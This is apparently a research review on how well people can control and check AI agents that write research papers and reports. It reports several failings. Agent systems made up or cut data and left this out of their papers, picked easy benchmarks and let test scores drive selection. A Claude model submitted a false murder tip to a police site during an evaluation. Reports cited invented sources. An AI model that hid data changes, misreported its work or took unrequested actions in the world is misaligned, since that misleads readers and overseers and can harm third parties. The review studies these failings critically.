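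**Easy benchmarks.** The systems had to choose four of 20 datasets. The datasets had random names, but the systems could see the best previous score on each, which was higher for easier datasets. The AI Scientist v2 took 47% of its choices from the easiest of five tiers, compared with 18% when it could not see those scores. Agent Laboratory took the first four datasets on the list in 82% of the runs where it made a choice, although the order changed every time.

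To detect peeking at test data, Luo and colleagues randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels. A method that had learned the rule perfectly would disagree with every flipped label, so it could score no more than about 80% or 70%. A much higher score would suggest that the system had trained on the test labels.

Neither system did so in its 20 runs, but the trap revealed that both sometimes used only part of the data or made up new data. One Agent Laboratory run slightly exceeded its limit because the system had tested its method on only part of the data. In another run, the system used a dataset it had made up, giving faster prototyping as the reason in its logs. Neither run's paper mentioned this. The AI Scientist v2 cut down the data or made up new data in five runs, three of which reported 100% accuracy. Its papers sometimes left out these changes to the data.

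**Favorable metrics.** The systems received two equally valid measures of accuracy. One gives more weight to items with more kinds of shape, and the other to items with more colors:

weighted accuracy = Σ(*cᵢ* × *rᵢ*) / Σ*cᵢ*

Here *cᵢ* is the number of different shapes (or colors) in item *i*, and *rᵢ* is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. If a method is right on an item with four shapes and wrong on an item with one, its ordinary accuracy is 50% but its shape-weighted accuracy is 4/5, or 80%. Luo and colleagues could lower either measure by flipping labels on the items with the most shapes or the most colors, and then see whether the systems reported only the better one.

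The tests showed no sign of deliberate cherry-picking. Agent Laboratory reported only the shape measure in all 20 runs where the instructions listed it first, even when the color measure gave a better result. When the color measure came first, the agent usually reported both. The AI Scientist v2 used neither measure in 16 of 40 runs and substituted others, such as training loss. A user who had asked for a particular measure would have lost control of that choice, even if the agent had no intent to deceive.

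Both systems run several experiments and use an internal scoring step to choose which one to develop or report. This choice should depend on the training and validation data, because the test data is meant to give one fair measurement at the end. Choosing by test results inflates the reported score. For example, if five methods all have a true accuracy of 70% and their errors are independent, the best score among them on a 1,000-item test set will be 71.7% on average.

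To see what drives the choice, Luo and colleagues gave each system five experiments and then reversed only their test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. This should not affect a sound selection process. Agent Laboratory chose the best experiment in 78.5% of trials before the swap and 43.5% afterwards. The AI Scientist v2 never chose the weakest experiment before the swap, but did so in 49% of trials afterwards. Because the swap was artificial, these figures measure how strongly test scores affect the choice, not how often the published result would change in practice.

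Both systems are from 2025 and run on models that are now old. Newer models may invent datasets less often. But the selection problem comes partly from the systems' design, which lets the scoring step see the test results, and a better model would not remove that access.

### What an auditor can find in the paper

A reader of the finished paper would struggle to detect most of these faults. Luo and colleagues assembled 200 projects for each fault, half with the fault and half without. They asked an LLM auditor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to identify the faulty projects, first from each project's paper alone and then from the paper, logs and code together.

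| Fault | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, paper with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Peeking at test data | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Favorable metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selecting on test results | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the paper alone barely helped this auditor. The F1 score, which combines the share of faulty projects the auditor caught with the share of its alarms that were correct, rose from 0.48 to 0.75. This is direct evidence that a trace makes an agent's work easier to verify, at least for another model.

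The result has two weaknesses. First, Luo and colleagues planted the peeking and cherry-picking because both were rare or absent in the systems' own work, and for peeking they edited the logs to match. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Second, the auditor was a model. A human specialist might notice more in the paper, or might not finish reading the logs.

Even with the logs, the auditor raised a false alarm on 30% of the sound projects. False alarms matter more when faults are rare. If 100 out of 1,000 papers had a fault, the auditor would catch about 78 of them but would also flag 270 of the 900 sound papers, so fewer than a quarter of its alarms would be right. Someone would still have to check the alarms by hand.

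Agents can also lose warnings before they write the final text. In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) had five small open models compress notes marked "unverified" for an agent's memory. With no attacker involved, 36% to 90% of the compressed notes presented the claim as fact. The claims were about whether someone had authorized an action, so the rates may differ for facts in a report, but an agent that condenses its notes before writing could lose a caveat in the same way.

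### Asking or guessing

An agent makes some of its hidden choices because the request leaves something out, and the simplest way to fill the gap is to ask the user. A model can fail to ask even when it can recognize the gap. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten models on 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. For example, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014.

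Most of the models Su and Cardie tested identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked whether a question was ambiguous. But when given the same questions to answer, the models nearly always answered them. Even the Claude models, which asked for clarification most often, did so in only about 5% of their responses to ambiguous questions.

The gap between recognizing ambiguity and asking about it is probably smaller than it appears. Most of the models also labeled many clear questions as ambiguous, so some of their apparent ability to recognize ambiguity was a tendency to use that label. The instructions to answer directly also discouraged questions, and the models are old, with GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 among the newest. Still, the models asked even less often when they also received passages from Wikipedia. This result is relevant to research agents, which always work with retrieved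 text and may proceed without asking for the same reason.

Earlier tests of agents with tools had similar results. *AgentAbstain* reviews one which found that when details needed for a tool were missing, agents tended to make them up instead of asking for them.

*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models on planning tasks where a missing fact can ruin the result. Its benchmark, Ask2Decide, has 43 tasks, such as routing vehicles and assigning staff. The agent receives a short request and a set of records. An operator, playing the person making the request, knows several facts that the records lack.

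In one task, the agent plans the morning's rides for two vehicles. The records list vehicle 1's return deadline as 11:40, but today it is 10:00. An agent that doesn't ask may send the vehicle on too long a route. The agent is told beforehand that its first plan will count, so it has good reason to ask before planning.

A fact is worth asking about only if it could change the plan. To measure this, Tang, Fan and colleagues define the regret of not knowing a fact:

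Δ = min over plans *x* of max[loss(*x*) without the fact, loss(*x*) with the fact]

The loss is 1 for an unworkable plan. Otherwise it is the fraction by which the plan falls short of the best one, up to a maximum of 1. The formula takes the larger of each plan's two possible losses, and Δ is the smallest of these. If the same plan is best either way, Δ is 0 and there is no need to ask the question. An optimization program calculates Δ for every hidden fact, so nobody has to judge whether a question was useful.

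For an agent that knows only the records, the 10:00 deadline has a regret of 0.353. Vehicle 2 also has a new deadline, 10:40, but that deadline has a regret of 0 because the best plan already meets it. Tang, Fan and colleagues call such a fact a twin. It sounds as important as the 10:00 deadline, so an agent that asks about everything will learn both equally often, while an agent that reasons about its plan should favor the 10:00 deadline.

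The value of a question also depends on what the agent already knows. Once it knows all the other hidden facts, the regret for vehicle 1's deadline drops to 0.007, while the regret for the 25-minute limit on each ride rises from 0 to 0.141. A fixed checklist of questions would therefore be a crude solution, because the best question changes as the answers come in.

The table shows the results for all 43 tasks, with an LLM playing the operator. Lower losses are better.

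| Model | Questions per task | First plans that were unworkable | Loss of first plan | Loss of first plan when told everything | Loss of final plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 | 0.62 |

When the agents received every fact at the start, only 5% to 28% of their plans were unworkable, so most of the failures came from missing information rather than an inability to plan. GPT-6.1 Sol solved almost every fully described problem but failed most of the time when it had to find out what the problem was.

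Asking more questions was not enough to learn the facts that mattered. The three models that asked regularly learned 39% to 52% of those facts and 32% to 41% of the twins, so they showed only a weak preference for useful questions. This preference disappeared on the larger tasks, where GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions per task and learned only 37% of the facts that mattered.

The test's rules make asking questions less productive than usual. The operator answers only questions about a specific object, so an agent that asks "Any other constraints?" learns nothing. In an ordinary conversation, a dispatcher might respond by mentioning the 10:00 deadline. The failure rates are therefore probably higher than they would be with a cooperative user. The comparison between useful facts and twins is less affected, because the rule applies to both.

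After a rejection, the agents could revise their plan up to twice, and all of them improved. GLM-5.3 Flash improved a great deal even though it had asked almost no questions, because an agent learns from a rejection that something is wrong, and often what it is. An agent that writes reports gets no such signal when, for example, it leaves Sunday services out of a bus briefing. Wen and colleagues note that unresolved ambiguity can cause a visible failure in tasks such as software engineering, whereas reports are difficult to verify.

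### Users played by models

Tests like these often use an LLM in place of the user, and the choice of stand-in can change the result. *IDRBench* (2026) compares research agents working alone with agents that can ask questions. Its simulated user answers those questions using a finished reference report that the agent can't see. Few real users have anything so definite in mind, so this setup can't show how an agent would cope with someone who is still working out what they want.

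Tang, Fan and colleagues had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions, all with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the agent, and compared them with an ordinary LLM operator on the same 22 tasks. The people wrote shorter replies. After a wrong plan, 43% of their replies rejected the plan or gave a hint without stating the fact that would fix it, compared with 7% of the LLM operator's replies.

When people played the operator, 33% of first plans were unworkable, compared with 49% when an LLM did. After revisions, the figures were 7.6% with people and 6.1% with the LLM, a small difference in the opposite direction. A simulated user can therefore make an agent look worse at one stage and better at the next. Tang, Fan and colleagues used the human replies to build a more realistic simulated operator, which left out the correcting fact 48% of the time, and compared the four models using that version. With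 either simulated operator, agents that had to ask for information did far worse on their first plan than agents that received everything at the start.

The human sessions were also easier than real work. The participants were not experts in routing or staffing, so each had a list of the hidden facts and a check that compared every plan with the true conditions. These aids are reasonable in a test of how agents ask questions, but a real dispatcher has to remember the 10:00 deadline without a list and notice when a plausible plan breaks it. If the dispatcher approves the first plan, the agent never gets the rejection that helped all four models recover.

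DELEGATE-52 and the AI scientist tests did not include a human reader. A bookkeeper who knows the Hack Club accounts might spot a wrong total immediately, or might file the ledger because it looks complete. How often people miss such errors also depends on how much time they have, how much they trust the agent and how serious a mistake would be for them. None of these tests varied those factors.

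## Audits and case reports of published AI-written documents

At least one person usually has the chance to stop a document before it is published, so published documents show which errors get past people. Tests of agents working alone cannot show this. Auditors mostly check the documents' citations, because anyone can look up whether a cited work exists.

### Three faults in sourcing

A claim can be badly sourced in three ways: the source does not exist, the source does not support the claim, or the claim cites no source. A bus briefing might cite an invented ministry report on evening services, cite real punctuality statistics for a statement about fares, or call passengers "broadly satisfied" without a citation. A quick search usually exposes the invented report, but catching the misused statistics requires reading them. A reader who doubts that passengers are satisfied has no source to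 check.

Large audits of scientific papers have mostly counted invented sources, but *MuninAI* (2026) notes in its review of this work that the CiteTracer framework separates whether a source exists from whether it supports the claim. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Mao and colleagues, 2025) audited support in generative search engines and deep-research agents, which answer questions with cited text based on web pages.

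They split each answer into statements and built two grids that link statements to sources. One grid records which sources the answer cites for each statement, and the other records which sources actually support it. Citation accuracy compares the two:

citation accuracy = citations whose source supports the statement / all citations

Suppose an answer makes five statements and cites one source for each of the first four. If only the first three sources support their statements, citation accuracy is 3/4, or 75%. The fifth statement doesn't affect this figure because it has no citation. But if none of the listed sources supports the fourth or fifth statement, two of the five statements are unsupported.

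Citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across the systems. At those rates, a report with 50 citations would have 10 to 30 that don't support the text. Deep-research modes could cite very thoroughly and were less overconfident, but their own sources still didn't support large fractions of their statements. A long list of references is therefore poor evidence that an answer is well supported.

Newer systems may do better than these 2025 ones. The measure also tests verifiability rather than truth, so it rightly counts a correct statement with the wrong citation as a failure.

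### Invented references in scientific papers

Several audits have counted references to works that don't exist. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) summarizes one that Topaz and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in 2026. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) covers a similar number of papers but includes preprints, which authors post before peer review. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) covers the language technology conferences ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, and *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) covers computing education research. According to Fortune (2026), GPTZero, a startup that sells software for detecting AI-written text and invented citations, checked papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

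| Papers examined | Invented references |
|---|---|
| About 2.5 million papers with 125.6 million references, January 2023 to February 2026 (*The Lancet*) | 4,046, in 2,810 biomedical papers |
| 2.5 million papers with 111 million references, from arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central | An estimated 146,932 in 2025 alone |
| All papers at ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, 2024 and 2025 | At least one in each of nearly 300 papers |
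| More than 4,000 papers at NeurIPS 2025 | Hundreds, in at least 53 papers |
| Computing education papers published by April 1, 2026 | 30, in 14 papers |

The figures from the two largest audits differ by a factor of 36, even though the larger one covers only 2025 and the *Lancet* count covers more than three years. Preprints may explain part of the gap, because no journal has vetted them. The larger figure is also an estimate, while Topaz and colleagues counted the fabricated references they identified. Neither figure is a reliable measure of how many fabricated references exist.

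The evidence for an increase is much stronger. In the *Lancet* audit, one paper in 2,828 had a fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in early 2026. At the main US conference on computing education, the number rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. Half of the affected papers Sakai and colleagues found came from EMNLP 2025, the most recent conference in their sample. More than 100 of those were in its main program or "Findings" volume, so even specialists in language models publish references that don't exist.

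Invented references also cluster within papers, so a reader who finds one has good reason to check the rest. The 17 from the 2026 computing education conference came from seven papers, and one paper at a smaller UK conference contained seven invented references.

Even at the latest rate in the *Lancet* audit, more than 99% of papers had no reference that the auditors identified as fabricated. DeepTRACE found that 20% to 60% of citations failed, but the figures are not comparable because DeepTRACE tested whether sources support the text in answers generated entirely by AI. People wrote many of the audited papers, and the audits tested only whether sources exist, so a paper could pass even if it misused every reference.

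### KPMG's report on agentic AI

KPMG's withdrawn report is useful for comparing the two tests because GPTZero applied both to the same citations. The consulting firm published *Total Experience: Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI* in October 2025. The report describes how companies around the world use AI to serve customers, and it has 45 citations, each attached to a case study from a particular country.

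In GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations*, the investigators report that only five citations accurately identify a real source. Another 28 have a likely match but get its title, author or date wrong, and 12 are too vague to trace. GPTZero called 16 of the 28 hallucinations and was unsure about the other 12. It then judged whether each likely match supported the case study. Combining its two lists gives this table:

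| Verdict on the citation | Supports the claim | Partly supports it | Does not support it | Not judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source exists as cited (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Unsure (12) | 5 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Hallucination (16) | 6 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Too vague to trace (12) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |

Only one of the five accurate citations fully supports its claim, while six of the 16 "hallucinations" lead to a real source that does. Checking only whether each reference exists would have rejected some sound claims and passed some false ones. These results are a reason not to assume that a real reference is reliable, although the numbers are small and GPTZero, which made all the judgments, did not try to verify every claim in the report.

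Many of the unsupported case studies present ordinary software as AI agents. The report describes a Japanese railway, JR East, using agents to recommend trips and predict disruptions, but the closest source is a 2019 press release that doesn't mention AI. The "agents" in the source for the Dutch telecom company KPN are human employees. The report also describes the Austrian electricity provider Verbund using agents to manage smart appliances and car charging, but the source is about Verbund's investment in a Swedish startup whose product works at the commercial and industrial level.

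GPTZero thinks someone probably asked a research tool for examples of companies using agentic AI in each market, and the tool supplied them whether or not they existed. If so, the request helped cause the error. An official who asks for "examples of cities that fixed their Sunday buses" runs the same risk, because the agent can satisfy the request more easily by stretching a source than by reporting that it found nothing.

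The report also contains a figure that readers cannot trace. It cites "KPMG research" for the claim that 55% of chief executives rank AI as their top investment priority. The share was 71% in KPMG's survey of chief executives released the same month, and 64% in the previous year's survey. The 55% may come from a different survey.

GPTZero found the errors through an automated search for reports with suspicious citations. The *Financial Times* then verified the errors, according to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies*. The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report* states that UBS, the UK's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London disputed what the report said about them. KPMG withdrew the report in June 2026, more than seven months after publication, and started an investigation. By then, trade publications and a major Czech newspaper had covered the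 report, and GPTZero found ChatGPT and Gemini citing it.

### Two government policies

In late June 2026, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) rewrote the rules of its Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program, which funds local projects. Public Citizen, an advocacy group that opposes the change, says on its case page *Hennepin County v. HHS* that the department announced new funding notices and cancelled most existing grants within 72 hours. HealthDay (2026) reported that two county governments and several health and education groups were among those who challenged the policy in court. They sued on July 14.

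Judge Christopher Cooper found that the notices cited public health studies that "appear either not to exist or not to support the propositions" attached to them. He called such errors "a hallmark of AI-generated citations" in the same passage, which Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* quotes. Of seven cited articles, two appeared to be entirely made up, and three more did not exist as cited.

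On August 19, about eight weeks after the policy appeared, Cooper (2026), in *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, blocked the department from implementing much of it while the case continues. The bad citations were only part of his reason. Education Week (2026) quotes him as saying that the department may not impose conditions that Congress did not intend or that are "unreasonable or unexplained". According to Common Dreams, he did not restore about $67 million in terminated grants because he was unsure he had the authority to, so discovering the bad citations did not undo all the harm to the people who had lost funding.

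Few reports or briefings ever get as much scrutiny as a lawsuit involves. In this case, the challengers had lawyers and a strong reason to look for mistakes, and a judge could hold the department to its stated evidence.

In April 2026, South Africa's government withdrew its draft national AI policy 17 days after publication because the document cited fake research, according to a Rest of World survey of such cases. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, wrote that the most plausible explanation was that "AI-generated citations were included without proper verification". He promised consequences for the people responsible for drafting and quality assurance.

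His statement implies that someone was responsible for checking the draft. The cabinet had also approved it on March 25, more than two weeks before publication, according to johanosteyn's newsletter post *AI Hallucinations Have Moved From the Chatbot to the Cabinet Room*. Ministers probably read the draft for its proposals, which included an ombudsperson and an insurance fund for people harmed by algorithms, rather than its footnotes.

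Readers can't easily tell which parts of an 86-page policy rest on invented sources, so the government had to withdraw all of it, even though those proposals might have been sensible whatever the document cited. The Next Web reported that the government gave no date for a new version.

### A false tip to the police

Outsiders can only infer how KPMG and the two governments used AI, but Anthropic has itself described the next case, which involved its own model. On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about a real unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists this as one of several actions the company had not intended.

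In an automated test, the model had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page had a form for tips about a killing. The model wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," and described seeing "someone matching the description" near a street named on the page, although the page contained no description of a suspect.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, but didn't rule out submitting forms. This underspecification had consequences outside the laboratory. Most people would consider a fake witness statement destructive, but the instructions left the agent to interpret the word, and nobody reviewed its interpretation before it submitted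 the form.

Anthropic found Claude's false tip in its own logs on September 28, 72 days after it was submitted, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The company told the police nine days later. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the police had not known about the tip, and then found it in their records, marked as spam and never forwarded. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

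Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal, which seems fair because no investigator received the tip. But a spam filter stopped it, rather than anyone's control over the agent. The log made the false tip easy to attribute once someone looked, but it offered no protection in the ten weeks before then. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works.

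The case is an imperfect guide to written reports because the model was inventing its own tasks in a test, and no user had asked for a tip. But it is the only one of the four cases where the public knows which model wrote the text, what instructions it had, and that no person approved the result.

### Attributing an error to AI

The evidence of AI involvement is much weaker in the other three cases. Malatsi called AI involvement the most plausible explanation. Cooper inferred it from the kind of error, which he called a "hallmark", but did not establish who or what wrote the notices. GPTZero also relied mainly on the errors, arguing that a person would not consistently paraphrase titles or mistake an article's topic for its author. Its detector also rated several of KPMG's case studies as probably AI-generated.

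These are reasonable grounds for suspicion, but GPTZero sells the tools that produced some of the evidence. It also acknowledges that its citation checker raises more false alarms than it misses real problems, because it flags any citation it can't verify online. In the audit of computing education papers, a manual check of 464 suspicious references confirmed only 30 as fabricated. The people who checked them were deliberately cautious, so some of the other 434 may also be fabricated, but a reference that looks wrong often has an ordinary explanation.

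Even if AI did produce the KPMG citations, people may have edited some of them. Nine consecutive citations near the end are formatted differently from the rest, and they include four of the five accurate ones. GPTZero suggests that a better tool or a human editor handled that part. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* lists the system and the extent of AI involvement as unconfirmed.

Summaries can easily omit such caveats. OECD's *KPMG AI Report Plagued by AI-Generated False Citations and Case Studies* (2026) states as fact that AI generated the citations and case studies, although GPTZero had written only that it suspected this. The summary is labeled as AI-written.

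The case for blaming AI is stronger when many documents are considered together. In the *Lancet* audit, one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference in 2023, compared with one in 277 in early 2026. Even if people caused every fabricated reference in 2023 and their error rate has not changed since, they would account for only about 10% of the affected papers in early 2026 (277/2,828). Something else must explain the other 90%, most obviously the spread of LLMs, although paper mills (businesses that sell fake research) may also have grown. This comparison can't show that AI invented a particular reference in a particular paper.

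Confirming that AI was involved would not show how people used it. An author may have written a paper and asked a chatbot only to complete the bibliography. A consultant may have directed an agent closely and then failed to check its sources. Without records of how a document was produced, nobody can distinguish these cases from one in which a naive agent wrote the whole document, so published errors are weak evidence about naive agents in particular.

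### What the reviewers missed

The cases are also subject to selection bias. GPTZero searched for reports with suspicious citations, and journalists have little reason to write about AI-assisted documents that turn out fine. The audits with a known number of papers avoid this problem, but they count only one kind of fault.

The cases and audits are biased toward errors that an outsider can find. A reader can search for a cited study or ask UBS whether a case study is true, but can't check a choice the agent never disclosed. Published documents therefore provide much more evidence about failures of verifiability than about loss of control.

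These cases are evidence of weak review at least as much as of missing review, because in several of them people had a chance to review the text. Each of the NeurIPS papers had at least three reviewers, and the South African policy went through the cabinet. GPTZero suspects that nobody at KPMG checked the citations, claims or sources before publication, though a firm of that size presumably had someone approve the report.

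Review is weak partly because of what reviewers think their job is. Peer reviewers mainly assess whether the methods and results are sound, and few have time to look up every reference. Ministers decide whether they support a policy. Another approver for the finished document would probably not have helped in either situation, unless that person was specifically assigned to open the sources and had enough time to do it.

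## Editable specifications compared with a naive agent

An editable specification lets a person correct an agent's plan before the agent writes the document, instead of only approving the finished document after the agent has made all its choices. ViviDoc, which generates teaching pages with interactive figures, works this way. Its developers wrote that naive agents produce "uncontrollable and unverifiable outputs", and they compared ViviDoc with two kinds of naive agent.

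### How ViviDoc builds a page

The user enters a topic, such as "What is Bernoulli's equation?", and four LLM agents work on it in turn. Tang and colleagues describe them in the longer of their two papers:

1. The Planner splits the topic into an ordered list of "knowledge units" and writes a document specification, or DocSpec. Each unit has a short summary, a description of what the reader should understand, and a design for an interactive figure.
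2. The Styler reads the DocSpec and suggests options for matters such as tone, terminology and animation. The user can pick an option, write a different one or leave the choice to the model.
3. The Executor generates the page one unit at a time. It writes the text first, using the earlier sections as context, and then the code for the figure.
4. The Evaluator checks that every unit exists and that its HTML (the code that structures a web page) is valid. If a check fails, the Executor can redo that part.

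Before the Executor starts, the user can reorder, rewrite, add or delete units, and change details such as the range of a slider. Once the page exists, the user can ask for further changes in a chat. The shorter paper describes a version without the Styler.

### The circle example

The design for each figure has four parts, which Tang and colleagues adapted from a framework by the visualization researcher Tamara Munzner:

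- **State:** the variables, with their ranges, starting values and formulas.
- **Render:** what appears on the screen for given values of the variables.
- **Transition:** how the reader's actions change the variables.
- **Constraint:** the relationship that the reader should discover by using the figure.

The example is a lesson about π. In State, the radius *r* is a slider from 0.5 to 5 that starts at 1. State also defines the circumference *C* = 2π*r*, the diameter *D* = 2*r*, and the ratio *C*/*D*. Render specifies a circle whose size reflects *r*, with labels for the other three values. Under Transition, dragging the slider changes *r* and updates everything else. The Constraint is that the ratio stays at about 3.14159 for any radius.

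| Radius | Circumference | Diameter | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.2832 | 2 | 3.1416 |
| 2 | 12.5664 | 4 | 3.1416 |
| 5 | 31.4159 | 10 | 3.1416 |

Tang and colleagues contrast this with a one-sentence description of the same figure that mentions a slider but omits its range, the formulas and the exact value of the ratio. A naive agent would fill in those details itself.

A teacher who would rather cover area can change the page without writing code. The teacher can add *A* = π*r*² to State, add a label to Render, and replace the Constraint with "doubling the radius multiplies the area by four". For example, the area is 3.14 at radius 1 and 12.57 at radius 2.

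Users can also introduce a mistake when they edit the plan. If the teacher extends the slider down to 0, the ratio becomes 0/0, which is undefined, and the label may show an error. The HTML would still be valid, so the Evaluator's structural checks would probably miss the problem.

Tang and colleagues call edits to the DocSpec "targeted and predictable". That is plausible for a slider range but less certain for a phrase like "a circle whose size reflects *r*", because the Executor is an LLM and has to interpret the words. Neither paper measures how often an edit produces the intended change in the finished page, which would be the most direct test of control.

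### Turning the Constraint into a test

In the shorter paper, Tang and colleagues write that the Constraint gives the Evaluator an objective criterion for verifying correctness. But the checks they describe there cover only whether the text is coherent, every unit is present and the HTML is valid. A page with the wrong formula for circumference could pass all three.

A program could test the Constraint directly. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *InteractScience*, did something similar for 150 science demonstrations. They started from a structured plan for each one and derived tests made of actions and assertions:

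*t* = {(*a*₁, *e*₁), …, (*a*ₙ, *e*ₙ)}

Each action *a* simulates user input, such as moving a slider, and each assertion *e* is a condition the page must then meet. The page passes only if every assertion holds. For the circle, the first action could set the radius to 2, and the first assertion could require the displayed ratio to be within 0.001 of 3.14159. The next pair could repeat this check with a radius of 5.

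This test alone would not be enough. If the Executor mistook the radius for the diameter, then with the slider at 2 the page would show a diameter of 2 and a circumference of 6.2832. Both numbers are half the correct values, but their ratio is still 3.1416. A page with "3.1416" typed in as a fixed label would pass too. The test also has to check the formulas in State, for example by requiring a circumference of 12.5664 at radius 2.

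Property-based testing runs a program on many generated inputs to check properties, which are rules that should hold for all inputs. *Spec-Driven PBT* (Shukla, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) examines where these properties should come from when an agent has written the program. It compares two testing agents on 25 applications that coding agents had built from written requirements. One wrote its first properties from the requirements before opening the code, while the other worked from the code alone.

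An LLM reviewer that did not know which agent had written each test counted 169 distinct candidate bugs. Both agents found 70 of them, the agent that began with the requirements found another 56, and the agent that used only the code found another 43. Shukla and colleagues explain that if a program applies a wrong rule consistently, it will pass any test derived from its own code. The halved values on the circle page are an error of this kind.

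The study doesn't show that requirements are the better source overall, because nobody knows the true number of bugs in these applications and the two agents' instructions differed in other ways. In a more closely matched comparison, rules from the requirements alone exposed fewer candidate bugs than rules from the code alone. Requirements and code seem to work best together.

A test based on a specification is also only as good as the specification. In one of ViviDoc's published examples, a reader scrolls to remove a wall between red and blue particles and watches entropy, a measure of disorder, increase. The State defines entropy as the percentage of particles that have crossed to the other side. By that formula, entropy would reach its maximum if every particle had swapped sides, even though the colors would then be fully separated again. A page could therefore follow the specification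 exactly and still teach incorrect physics. Someone who knows the subject has to read the plan to catch such an error, and an editable DocSpec at least makes that possible.

Other Constraints are hard to test. The one for the Lorenz attractor, a famous example of chaos, is that the trajectory never repeats, which no finite run can confirm.

The text in each unit has no Constraint, only a description of what the reader should understand. A bus briefing is mostly text, so its specification would need to add checkable rules, such as the formula for excess waiting time and a threshold for "fairly reliable".

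### ViviDoc against a single model call

For the shorter paper, Tang and colleagues sampled ten topics and generated two pages on each, one with ViviDoc and one with a naive agent, which here meant a single request to the model for a complete web page. Both methods used Gemini 3 Flash, and nobody edited ViviDoc's plans. Three experts in educational content or visualization rated the 20 pages from 1 to 5 without knowing which method produced them.

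| Quality | ViviDoc | Single call |
|---|---|---|
| Content richness | 4.17 | 2.07 |
| Interaction quality | 4.00 | 2.40 |
| Visual quality | 3.73 | 2.37 |

Human experts made these judgments blind. Ten topics and three raters are too few for precise estimates, but a gap as large as two points on a five-point scale is unlikely to be due to chance.

The cause of the gap is much less clear. Tang and colleagues write that the result confirms the central role of the four-part figure design, but ViviDoc also gave each section its own model call, retried failed fragments and checked the result. A model that writes ten sections separately will usually produce more material than one that must fit everything into a single response, with or without a good plan. The comparison shows that the whole pipeline is better than one call, which is a weak baseline for an agent in 2026.

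### The same pipeline without the specification

The longer paper has a better baseline, which keeps ViviDoc's generation pipeline but removes the DocSpec, so the system works directly from the topic. Tang and colleagues tested both versions with three models, again without human control. An LLM, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged the content and the interaction design.

| Model | Version | Content richness | Interaction quality | Controls that responded | Characters per second |
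|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | No DocSpec | 4.00 | 3.24 | 85% | 539 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | DocSpec | 5.00 | 4.58 | 92% | 505 |
| Mistral Small | No DocSpec | 4.44 | 2.36 | 61% | 695 |
| Mistral Small | DocSpec | 5.00 | 3.24 | 65% | 562 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | No DocSpec | 4.11 | 2.76 | 70% | 355 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | DocSpec | 4.56 | 3.57 | 73% | 178 |

The DocSpec improved interaction quality by 41% on Gemini, 37% on Mistral and 29% on Qwen. The improvement probably isn't specific to one model, since it appears with three models from different companies. The gap in content richness was 1.00 on Gemini and 2.10 in the ten-topic study. The raters and topics differed, so these gaps aren't strictly comparable, but they are consistent with the pipeline having caused part of the gap in the ten-topic study.

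Interaction quality combines two measurements:

interaction quality = design score × share of controls that respond

The judge scores the design from 1 to 5 on whether the controls serve a clear purpose. A program operates each button or slider and checks whether the page changes, which gives the share of controls that work. Dividing the averages gives a rough design score for each version. On Gemini, it rises from about 3.8 (3.24/0.85) to about 5.0 (4.58/0.92). On Mistral and Qwen, it rises almost as much, from about 3.9 to between 4.9 and 5.0. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the judge's opinion of the design, while the share of working controls rose by only 3 to 7 percentage points.

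With the DocSpec, Gemini and Mistral both averaged 5.00 for content richness, the maximum score. The judge gave essentially every page full marks, so these scores can't distinguish a good page from an excellent one. In a separate test with Gemini 3 Flash, human raters gave ViviDoc lower scores, 4.43 for content and 4.33 for interaction design.

That test had 12 raters and 36 pages, covering nine topics and four systems. The judge's scores correlated well with the raters', at 0.84 for content richness and 0.87 for interaction quality. However, the other three systems were general-purpose agent frameworks, and two of them often produced pages whose controls barely worked. A judge can match people closely across such a wide range of quality and still be unreliable when comparing two similar versions of one system, and no human rated the version without the DocSpec.

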